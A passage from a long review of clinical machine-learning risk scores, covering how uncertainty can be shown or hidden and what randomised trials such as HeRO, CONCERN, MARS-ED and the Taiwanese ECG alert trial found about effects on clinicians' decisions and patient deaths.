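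For a new patient, the software lists every outcome whose error would be 0.7 or less. If the predicted risk is 85%, "sepsis" would have an error of 0.15 and "no sepsis" an error of 0.85, so the software lists only sepsis. If the risk is 50%, both errors would be 0.5, so it lists both, which amounts to "don't know".

The list will include the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new patient comes from the same mix of patients as the other 99. Her error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even with a bad model, which will produce "don't know" more often.

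But the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 100 of the hospital's next 1,000 patients have had a transplant. The list could be right for 864 of the other 900 but only 36 of the transplant patients, and still be right for 900 of the 1,000 overall. If deterioration is rare, a list that always contained only "will not deteriorate" could also meet the 90% target while missing every case, like the program that called everyone low-risk. The guarantee also fails if the mix of patients changes, as it may when a hospital adopts a model that another hospital calibrated.

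Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, tried a version of the method outside acute care. Sensors in eight older people's homes recorded behaviour such as night-time bathroom trips, and a model used this to detect infections. To get intervals on the probability scale, the researchers recoded "infection" as 0.75 and "no infection" as 0.25, and aimed for intervals that would include the correct value 90% of the time. Even if they had met that target, the intervals would not have been ranges for the patient's risk, because they were designed to include one of these two assigned values.

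The published results also suggest that the intervals didn't work. They were 0.2 wide on average, which is too narrow to include both possible values. An interval could therefore contain the true value only when the model had picked the right answer, which it did on about 70% of days.

### What clinicians think of the displays

Ugwu and colleagues asked 42 nurses about these conformal intervals and about naive ones, which showed how much the trees in a model disagreed. The nurses found the naive intervals unclear and of little clinical value, and the conformal ones clear, trustworthy and useful. But the naive intervals were three times as wide, and with them the software returned "I don't know" 73% of the time, compared with 22% for the conformal ones. The nurses may have preferred the conformal intervals because they were narrower. One nurse would have been more inclined to use the tool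 "if the confidence range was smaller". A nurse can't tell from a graph whether an interval is narrow because the prediction is good or because the calculation is wrong.

Another nurse thought the graphs could help decide whether to order a urine test. A hospital would want staff to respond to an uncertain prediction this way, but Ugwu and colleagues did not check whether the graphs would lead anyone to order the test.

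Clinicians in intensive care may not prefer the display that makes them think about uncertainty. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) showed five clinicians at a children's hospital hand-drawn sketches that tracked a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. One sketch had a shaded band around the line, another used the size of the marks to highlight low uncertainty, and another changed the colour where uncertainty was high.

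All five clinicians at first preferred the shaded band, but when they discussed how it might affect their plans, they talked mainly about the score. Two of them found the sketch that used size unintuitive, but it led all five to discuss how the score and its uncertainty were related. They all distrusted the sketch that used colour because it reminded them of a faulty monitor.

The clinicians cared more about why a prediction was uncertain than about how uncertain it was. They said that a rising risk would always make them reassess the patient, however uncertain it was. As one put it, "when the trend is changing you'd always need to verify". They wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk and whether any were missing, perhaps because a sensor had fallen off. This would let them distinguish a patient who needs a new measurement from one whom the model couldn't assess well even with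 one. Because the clinicians were looking at sketches without scales and weren't treating patients, Harrigan and colleagues could learn what they noticed but not what they would do.

In an experiment outside medicine, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (*When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, 2020) asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate apartment rents, then showed them a model's prediction and let them revise their estimates. Those who also saw a graph of the model's uncertainty gave final estimates closer to the prediction, on average, than those who saw the prediction alone. This happened even when the graph showed a very wide range of possible rents, or had two peaks with the prediction in the unlikely gap between them. The evidence is weak because chance could explain the differences (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, displaying uncertainty could increase over-reliance on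 predictions instead of reducing it.

The best evidence from real patient care is also discouraging. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed the model's less confident orange marks almost as often as its red ones.

### Hiding the score

If clinicians don't discount uncertain predictions, software could hide them, which is called selective prediction or suppression. In the experiment with 259 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues hid 28 mostly wrong predictions from one group. They also published results for the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right and were shown to both groups. The third row of the table is an average of the first two, weighted by the number of predictions.

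| Correct answers | No model | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 28 mostly wrong predictions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis, 107 mostly right predictions | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| Diagnosis, all 135 predictions | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| Treatment, 28 mostly wrong predictions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

The average suggests that the model helped a little with diagnosis even when clinicians saw its mistakes, and helped more when they didn't. The estimate is rough, and practice may explain some of the gain, because clinicians always judged the cases without the model first. For treatment, clinicians lost accuracy when they saw the wrong predictions, and hiding those predictions recovered less than half of the loss.

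One reason may be that the message shown in place of a prediction is itself information. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when they saw this message, and they missed more treatments than they had with no model. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the hidden one.

The researchers chose the 28 predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses. A hospital can't do this for a new patient, so it needs software that estimates which predictions are likely to be wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested such software on emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. The software, a second model that they call an auditor, hid predictions that were highly uncertain or likely to be wrong.

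The researchers took each clinician's judgement from the record and used rules to simulate how a prediction would change it, so no clinicians took part. Simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about certain patients, such as those who were elderly or took many drugs, and accepted one warning in five about the rest. They ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table gives the AUROC for two tasks: predicting at triage who would die or need intensive care, and predicting at discharge who would return within 30 days.

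| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Best result with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Discharge was the only stage where hiding predictions worked better than showing them all, and there clinicians outperformed the model. Even at discharge, hiding predictions added about 0.01 to the clinicians' own AUROC in Nashville and lowered it in Boston. At triage, where the model outperformed clinicians, hiding its predictions deprived them of useful help.

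The discharge results may be unreliable. Nearly half of the patients were counted as returning within 30 days, and the clinician's decision to admit or discharge predicted these returns with an AUROC above 0.9. Both figures are surprisingly high, possibly because some hospital admissions were counted as both the decision and the outcome.

The simulation also assumes that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would if the model didn't exist. Jabbour and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how people would interpret a missing prediction. Withholding a prediction also gives the clinician no hint about what to check next.

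### Naming the test that would help most

SepsisLab is the most direct attempt to use uncertainty to guide information gathering. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, built this prototype after interviewing five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model and come to ignore it. One emergency doctor said that relying on it would usually put her team three to four hours behind. Another participant doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change the decision. The clinicians wanted help choosing what to order and when.

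SepsisLab draws a patient's risk of sepsis as a line that runs four hours into the future, with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also ranks up to five missing laboratory tests by how much each would narrow the band:

1. The software fills in all the missing results with plausible values many times, recalculates the risk each time, and measures how much it varies.
2. For one missing test, such as lactate, it draws 500 possible results. For each of them, it fills in the other missing values again and measures how much the risk still varies.
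3. It averages those 500 figures and subtracts the average from the original variation. The test with the largest reduction goes to the top of the list.

If the risk band is now 12 percentage points wide, and would narrow to 5 with a lactate result or 10 with a white cell count, lactate is ranked first. A clinician can select one or more tests and see the expected band before ordering them.

SepsisLab uses a different measure of uncertainty to decide whether to ask for more tests at all. For a predicted risk p, the measure is entropy:

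−p log(p) − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest when the predicted risk is 50% and doesn't depend on the width of the interval. With natural logarithms and a cut-off of 0.5, for example, the software would prompt clinicians for more data whenever the risk was between about 20% and 80%. So it would prompt them to order tests for the man with pneumonia, whose risk is well established, but not for the woman with the rare blood disease.

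The ranking also doesn't account for whether a result would change the treatment. A test that narrowed a risk from 60–95% to 75–85% could rank first even though the doctor would treat the patient either way. The ranking doesn't count the harm or delay a test causes either. This matters because doctors may order too many tests. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, a 2018 paper on choosing tests by algorithm, cites medical reviews that warn of this.

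Zhang and colleagues tested the software on old intensive care records. The AUROC was 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the software selected. This shows that the model can predict almost as well with a few well-chosen results as with all of them. But they did not compare the selection with the same number of tests chosen by a doctor or at random, so a standard set of sepsis tests might have done as well.

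The same six clinicians then tried the prototype for about half an hour each, with data from ten past patients. All six liked the test recommendations. One doctor said, "You got it, buddy, I will order those labs", which could be a sensible response to a useful suggestion or a sign of over-reliance. Some participants worried that the predictions might be unreliable, and one warned against showing too much information at once.

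Zhang and colleagues only measured opinions. They did not compare what clinicians ordered with and without SepsisLab, or check whether the extra tests led to better diagnoses. They chose the shaded band partly because earlier research had found that confidence intervals inspire trust, although other formats had produced more accurate judgements of risk.

### Which designs have changed decisions

Of these designs, only hiding wrong predictions has clearly changed clinicians' decisions in an experiment. That experiment used written cases, the researchers chose which predictions to hide, and clinicians missed more treatments when predictions were hidden. The evidence on shaded bands, conformal intervals and recommended tests is what clinicians said they liked or disliked.

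A hospital that wants to show uncertainty now could start by listing missing or outdated measurements next to the score. The critical care clinicians asked for this kind of information, and a doctor can act on it by ordering the tests needed. Researchers could test the list by randomly assigning clinicians to see it or not, then counting how many of the extra tests changed a patient's treatment.

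## Do patients do better when a score is simply displayed?

A display can improve a clinician's estimates or change which tests she orders without improving patients' health. The trials of low scores counted deaths and complications mainly to check that doing less was safe. In six other trials, researchers hoped a forecast or warning would improve care, but let clinicians decide how to respond. Four of these trials found no benefit, and the other two found that fewer patients died.

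### Forecasts of survival

The question goes back to SUPPORT, an American study of seriously ill hospital patients, published in 1995. In the first phase, the investigators found that many patients spent their last days in intensive care and that doctors often didn't know whether a patient wanted to be resuscitated. They thought better forecasts might help. In the second phase, which covered 4,804 patients at five teaching hospitals, some doctors received written estimates of each patient's chance of survival up to six months ahead. A nurse also talked to the patients, their families and their doctors about the outlook and the patients' wishes.

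None of SUPPORT's five main measures improved. These included when doctors wrote orders not to resuscitate, how much pain patients had, and how long they spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. The trial aimed to improve the care of dying patients, not to make them live longer. The intervention included a nurse as well as the risk estimates, which makes the lack of any effect more striking.

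The REVEAL-HF trial tested showing clinicians a forecast without involving a nurse. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 3,124 adults in Yale's health system hospitals. Software calculated each patient's risk of dying within a year, and an alert in the electronic record showed it to the clinicians of about half the patients, chosen at random. The primary outcome, death within a year or readmission within 30 days, occurred in 38.9% of patients whose clinicians saw the risk and 39.3% of the others. According to The Hospitalist, the alert also didn't appear to change which treatments patients were offered.

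The result is compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer bad outcomes to 3 points more, so a modest benefit is still possible. AJMC quotes the researchers as saying that the forecast may have helped some kinds of patient, in groups too small for the trial to detect the effect. But if treatment didn't change, few patients are likely to have benefited.

Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, told Healio (2022) that clinicians "do not know what to do with this information" and that risk scores need to come with recommendations. That is plausible, but the trial can't show that recommendations would have worked, because every clinician in it saw either a forecast alone or no forecast. 2 Minute Medicine suggests that interviewing the clinicians might have helped explain the result.

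A simpler explanation is that the forecast had little bearing on treatment. Doctors should offer much the same drugs to most patients whose hearts pump weakly, whether their risk of dying within a year is 10% or 40%, although patients at higher risk may benefit more. Similarly, the oncologists improved their forecasts without changing their referrals. A one-year risk could matter more when deciding on a heart transplant or hospice care, but few patients in a general heart failure trial face either decision at any given time.

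### A forecast that beat the doctors' own

MARS-ED, a trial at one Dutch emergency department, used a score that forecasts over a shorter period. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, RISKINDEX, which uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood tests to predict death within 31 days and gives a score from 0 to 100.

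A doctor fully assessed the patient, then answered questions about her impression, such as how worried she was and whether she would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. For patients in the display group, a researcher then showed the doctor the score, along with the average risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex. The researcher asked whether the score was higher or lower than she had expected and whether she wanted to change her plan. She could reassess the patient, order more tests, ask a specialist, change her mind about admission, or add or remove limits on treatment.

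ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports results for 1,303 patients. RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84 for death, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers. Yet doctors changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar.

The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths. Its results are compatible with anything from 26 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 29 more. But it was large enough to show that the score rarely changed a plan under these conditions, because one change in 644 makes a true rate above 1% very unlikely. If doctors do nothing differently when they see the score, a larger trial is unlikely to find that patients live longer.

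The doctors did learn something from the score, which was higher than they expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%. About 170 patients therefore looked more likely to die than their doctors had thought. In principle, a doctor surprised in this way should at least consider reassessing the patient, and the researchers offered that option. Perhaps many of these patients were old or had incurable illnesses, and their doctors had underestimated the chance of death without missing anything treatable.

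The procedure also made a change of plan unlikely. Each doctor had just made a decision and described her impression to a researcher, who then asked whether the score had changed her mind. Doctors of patients in the comparison group answered the same questions about their impressions, which may have made them think harder about prognosis than usual. MARS-ED therefore tested what a score adds after a doctor has considered the risk and decided what to do. RISKINDEX needs only blood results from the first two hours, so a hospital could show the score earlier, which might have a different effect.

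### A warning on the ward

A warning that a patient may collapse in the next few hours should be more useful than a forecast of death within a month. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such warning display, CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories), at the University of Virginia. The software uses continuous signals from patients' heart and breathing monitors. According to the researchers' earlier protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), the aim was to give staff time to act before an emergency transfer to intensive care.

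The trial covered 10,422 hospital visits to an 85-bed ward for heart patients. Some beds had a display of the patient's changing risk, the trend that the Brisbane doctors had wanted, and others had none. The researchers trained the staff extensively but did not require them to respond to the display or tell them how.

Keim-Malpass and colleagues found no difference between patients with and without the display in how long they went without a serious event over 21 days. Serious events were death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency insertion of a breathing tube, and emergency transfer to intensive care. Among patients who had an event, those with the display went longer before it happened, but chance could explain that.

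Patients whose score rose sharply at some point stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for the others. This difference is weak evidence of how well the score works. The score may have detected illness, but a longer stay also gives it more time to rise sharply.

A more serious problem is that clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and tended to move sicker patients towards them. The researchers stopped counting a patient's events after such a move. Suppose each group has 500 patients, 50 of whom would have an event under usual care, and the display prevents ten of those events in its group. A full count would give 40 events with the display and 50 without it. But if staff notice ten patients without the display getting worse and move them to beds with displays before they have an event, any events those patients go on to have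 aren't counted. Both groups then have 40 events, so the display appears to have no effect even though it prevented ten events.

Nobody knows whether this happened, and the display may have had no effect. The moves suggest that clinicians wanted the display for their sickest patients, although those beds may have had other advantages. Either way, the null result is weaker evidence than a trial of 10,422 visits would normally provide.

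### Premature babies and the HeRO monitor

The best evidence that a display can save lives comes from premature babies. A premature baby with a bloodstream infection may look almost normal until she is very ill, but hours or days earlier her heart rate often varies less than usual and briefly slows from time to time. The HeRO monitor detects these patterns and calculates how the baby's risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours compares with the average.

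*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring in very low birth weight neonates* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) randomised 3,003 babies with birth weights under 1,500 grams in the intensive care units of nine American hospitals. All the babies had the heart rate monitor, but staff could see the score for only half of them. The score appeared on a separate screen with a graph of the past five days, and it updated every hour.

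| | Score displayed | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Deaths | 122 of 1,500 (8.1%) | 152 of 1,489 (10.2%) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first proven sepsis | 36 of 358 (10.0%) | 61 of 379 (16.1%) |
| Blood cultures per month for suspected sepsis | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 |

The first row was the primary outcome, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). The fall in deaths was a secondary result (p = 0.04). The two outcomes are closely related, so the secondary result calls for less caution than usual when a trial misses its primary outcome. Babies in both groups spent about 13 days on a ventilator, so nearly all of the 2.3-day difference came from the deaths, and the primary outcome was a noisier measure of the same benefit.

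The evidence for the fall in deaths is still fragile. By a simple comparison of the two death rates, one more death among the babies with the display would have made the difference statistically non-significant. With 1,500 babies in each group, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a fall from 10.2% to 8.1%, and significant effects found in trials that small are often overestimates. Two of the researchers also held shares in the company that makes the monitor.

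The pattern of deaths makes a real effect more likely. The display group had 30 fewer deaths, and deaths in the month after proven sepsis, which a sepsis warning should help prevent, account for 25 of the 30. The display could have affected which babies had a blood culture, and so which were counted as having sepsis, but slightly fewer babies in the display group had proven sepsis even though more cultures were taken. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival for very low birth weight infants* cites a later analysis of the same trial in which the death rate after infection fell from 19.6% to 11.8%.

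HeRO is also a rare case in which a score seems to have led clinicians to gather more information, to patients' benefit. Staff took about 10% more blood cultures but did not give significantly more antibiotics. We can't tell from the trial whether the cultures themselves saved lives, because a nurse who sees a rising score may also examine the baby more often or call a doctor sooner.

The average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was only 0.62%, so a baby at four times the average had a risk of about 2.5%. That can easily be high enough to justify a blood culture, because the test does little harm and untreated sepsis can quickly kill a premature baby, though many clinicians would dismiss the same risk on an adult ward. The screen showed a fourfold increase instead of the percentage, which may have made staff more likely to respond, although the trial didn't compare the two formats.

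The trial had no alerts, thresholds or required actions, as *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine originated in the neonatal ICU* emphasises. But the researchers had taught doctors and nurses that they should examine the baby and consider blood tests when the score rose. Staff could ignore this advice, but it makes it slightly misleading to call the intervention a simple display.

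### Making nurses' worry visible

CONCERN, the other trial with a positive result, took place on adult wards and in intensive care units. Its model uses signs in the record that a nurse is worried. For example, a nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy is every six, or hold back a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is 60 when it is usually 90. The model estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon, updated every hour.

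Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). On half of the units, every nurse and prescriber saw the icon on the patient list that opens when they log in. The researchers did not ask for any particular response, and the hospitals' policies on when to call for help stayed the same on all units. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) adds that staff could open the icon to see which factors had determined the score and how it had changed over up to 72 hours. Staff also received training, with pocket cards and posters.

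The table shows the number of hospital stays in which each event was the first serious one. A ratio below 1 means a lower risk with the display.

| First serious event | Display (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |

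Patients on units with the display also went home sooner, after an average of 6.6 days instead of 7.2. The rise in transfers is consistent with doctors recognising sick patients earlier and moving them. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that the display prevented one death for every 250 patients. A 36% lower risk of death would be a remarkable effect for a coloured icon that nobody has to act on, so it matters a lot how the researchers counted and adjusted the deaths.

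### How CONCERN counted deaths

The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, hospital system, long-term illnesses and whether the patient was in intensive care at the time. Adjusting for intensive care was essential because more patients die there and, by chance, 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 display units. Adjustment reduced the apparent fall in the risk of death from 42% to 36%. It could not fully correct for differences in how ill patients were, because long-term illnesses don't show how sick someone currently is.

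Patients also moved between units with and without the display. Rossetti and colleagues therefore let a patient's group change during the stay, and assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died. If a patient spent five days on a ward with the display and died the next day on a unit without it, the death would count against usual care, and the reverse could also happen.

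The analysis of deaths also stopped at a patient's first serious event. If a doctor unexpectedly transferred a patient to intensive care and he died there a week later, the trial counted the transfer but not the death. This could make the display look more beneficial than it was, because it was associated with more transfers. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths on the display units than expected, and about 100 more transfers. If a quarter of those extra transferred patients later died, 25 deaths would be missing from the count, which would explain some of the benefit but not most of it. The lower rate of sepsis on the display units would have the opposite effect, because it left more patients there whose deaths would be counted.

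The researchers also excluded patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any other event. If a red icon prompted a doctor to discuss the patient's wishes, and the patient then chose such an order and died, the death would not count. SUPPORT gives some reason to doubt that a display leads to many more of these conversations. Still, counting every death under the unit that first admitted the patient would give a result that is much easier to trust, even though patients moving between units would make any real benefit look smaller.

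The researchers' change to their analysis plan is less worrying. They had intended to compare units before and after the display began, but dropped this comparison because so many patients moved. According to Rossetti, the original plan already included the patient-level analyses they used instead.

CONCERN probably did some good, since the fall in deaths is large and earlier transfer could plausibly explain it. The size of the benefit is much less certain than the published range (a 22% to 47% lower risk of death) suggests. That range accounts for chance, but not for deaths that the analysis left out or assigned to the other group.

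### Why some displays helped and others did not

| Trial | What clinicians saw | When they saw it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Chance of surviving up to six months | During the hospital stay | No change in care |
| REVEAL-HF | Risk of death within a year | During the hospital stay | No benefit |
| MARS-ED | Risk of death within 31 days | After making a plan | One plan changed |
| CoMET | Changing risk of deterioration | Continuously | No benefit |
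| HeRO | Risk of sepsis in the next 24 hours, compared with average | Updated hourly | Fewer deaths |
| CONCERN | Colour for the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours | Updated hourly | Fewer deaths |

MARS-ED is strong evidence against a lack of new information as a general explanation for why scores fail, because RISKINDEX ranked patients better than the doctors did and differed from their expectations about half the time. New information may still be necessary for a score to help. HeRO detects patterns that no nurse can see by glancing at a heart monitor. Sarah Rossetti, who led the CONCERN trial, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the software makes nurses' instincts "visible to the entire care team".

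The benefit of displaying a score may also depend on who sees it. In MARS-ED, a researcher showed the score to the doctor who had just assessed the patient. CONCERN displayed an icon to people who might not have seen the patient for hours and so had more to learn from it. But a displayed score can also help staff who are already at the bedside, as the HeRO score did.

Timing may explain much of the MARS-ED result, since doctors had already made their plans when they saw the score. But it doesn't explain why CoMET failed, because staff could see that score at any time.

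Whether the score suggests an action explains more of the results, and it also seemed to matter in the trials of low scores. A doctor who sees a high one-year risk of death has no obvious next step. When a baby's sepsis score rises, though, a nurse can examine the baby and ask for a blood culture, and antibiotics may then save the baby's life. None of the forecasts of death changed outcomes or care, and both successful displays warned of a danger that staff could look for that day. These are only six trials, and they also differ in other ways, so they can't establish this as a rule.

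CoMET is the exception, and HeRO is a useful comparison because Randall Moorman helped to run both trials. Both displays used signals from bedside monitors to show a changing short-term risk, and neither required staff to respond. But HeRO warned mainly of one treatable illness, which about a quarter of the babies in its trial had at some point, while CoMET's general deterioration score doesn't show which illness to look for. The babies also spent an average of about two months in intensive care, so staff had far more time than in CoMET to learn each baby's usual score.

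CONCERN is harder to reconcile with CoMET, because both warned of general deterioration in adults. Statistical power accounts for part of the difference. At CONCERN's death rates, a trial of CoMET's size would have had, at best, about a two-in-three chance of detecting the same fall in deaths. When a patient changed beds, CoMET also stopped counting, while CONCERN switched the patient to the other group. CoMET's method could hide a real benefit, and CONCERN's could exaggerate one if patients tended to leave display units shortly before they died.

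Contact between the groups may also have affected the results. All the CoMET patients were on one ward, so a nurse who learned from the display to watch for subtle changes could also watch for them in patients without a display. CONCERN made this less likely by randomising whole units, though doctors who worked on several units could still apply what they had learned on one to patients on another.

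## Do patients do better when a score triggers a response?

Staff in the CoMET and CONCERN trials could respond to the score or ignore it. At other hospitals, when a patient's score crosses a threshold, software notifies a particular nurse, doctor or team and prompts them to act. Hospitals have reported fewer deaths with several of these programmes, but most of the programmes did not randomise patients. Most of the randomised trials found no benefit, with a trial in Taiwan the main exception.

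### A text message about a heart tracing

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested software that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 doctors. If the software rated a patient in the alert group above the 95th percentile for risk, the doctor got a text message within minutes. The message warned of a high risk of death and added, "Please intensively attend to the patient’s conditions," according to The Educated Patient's *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*. For patients in the comparison group, the same doctors read the tracing without the software. The researchers asked the doctors to take an alert seriously but choose the care themselves, Merschel (2023) reports in *Can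 EKGs read by AI save lives?*

The table includes death rates for high-risk patients from a conference abstract by Lin, Lin and Liu, *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*.

| Within 90 days | Alerts sent | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Deaths, high-risk patients | 16.0% of 709 | 23.0% of 688 |
| Deaths from heart disease, high-risk patients | 0.2% | 2.4% |

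The overall result only just reached statistical significance (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The evidence is stronger for high-risk patients (0.69, 0.53 to 0.90), and the researchers had planned that analysis in advance. Any benefit should appear in this group, because only these patients' doctors got a message. One fewer death for every 14 high-risk patients is a very large effect for a text message. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, rates it as highly as the best treatments in medicine.

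The fall of more than 90% in deaths from heart disease is less certain than it sounds, because the percentages work out to only about 16 deaths without alerts and one or two with them. They also imply that about two-thirds of the deaths avoided among high-risk patients would have had causes other than heart disease. The software therefore seems to have detected serious illness in general, and high-risk patients did receive more intensive care when their doctors got the alert. Chin Lin, who led the research, told Merschel that the patients who benefited most had less obvious signs of illness. Doctors would have given the others intensive care anyway.

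The same doctors treated both groups, which could have exaggerated the benefit. Suppose two equally ill patients need the last free intensive care bed. If the alert leads doctors to give the bed to the patient in the alert group, that patient may live and the other may die, and the trial will show a benefit although no extra patient survived. The researchers found similar outcomes among low-risk patients in both groups, but that doesn't rule out harm to high-risk patients in the comparison group. Several of the researchers may also profit if the software sells outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

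The result is surprising because the forecasts of death in REVEAL-HF and MARS-ED changed almost nothing. Unlike those forecasts, the ECG message went to doctors for only one patient in eleven, soon after the test, and included a request to act.

A related trial found no such benefit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that checks hospital inpatients' electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Doctors with the software ordered heart ultrasound scans for 17.1% of patients, compared with 17.3% for doctors without it. Deaths were also similar, at 4.3% of patients with the software and 4.5% without. There was little reason to expect fewer deaths if the software didn't lead doctors to investigate further.

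### Paging a nurse, then a team

*A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) describes a trial that ran for most of 2011 at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, Missouri. The researchers used records dating back to 2007 to build a model that estimated patients' risk of transfer to intensive care. They randomised eight wards, four with alerts and four without. On the alert wards, software paged the charge nurse when a patient's risk passed a threshold. The nurse had to assess the patient and telephone the doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked very ill. On the other wards, the software recorded alerts without sending them, so the researchers could compare patients who had crossed the same threshold.

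| Patients who crossed the threshold | Nurse paged (1,194 patients) | Nurse not paged (1,159 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% |

In this trial, paging a nurse was not enough to help patients, even though the alerts predicted deaths well. Patients with an alert were nearly nine times as likely to die as patients without one, and half the alerts came at least eight hours before the death. But the researchers did not check whether the nurses made the calls, or whether doctors changed anything when they did, so it is unclear whether a better response would have helped.

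The hospital then sent the alerts to people who could treat the patient. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) randomised 571 patients to have their alerts either sent to the rapid response team or hidden. Intensive care transfers were almost equal, at 17.8% with alerts sent and 18.2% with alerts hidden. Deaths did not fall either, though patients whose alerts were sent had a modestly shorter stay. Because the trial was small, the transfer result is compatible with anything from about 7 fewer transfers per 100 patients to 6 more. *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, a commentary on later research into this kind of alert, notes that the hospital already had a response team and that the alerts did not seem to add to it.

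An alert may work better when it leads directly to one treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which the software flagged the patient and notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the control group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department. The pharmacist knew exactly what to do with the message, whereas a charge nurse who learns that a patient may deteriorate still has to find out why.

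### Kidney alerts and the deaths at two hospitals

An alert can also do harm. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often causes no symptoms. The alert wasn't a risk score, because it reported an injury that blood tests had already shown, but the trial likewise tested interrupting clinicians to get a response.

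The alert appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record. It stopped for 48 hours after that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. It linked to a list of tests, but the researchers did not suggest how to treat the patient.

| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Same outcome, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% |
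| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% (59) | 8.6% (33) |

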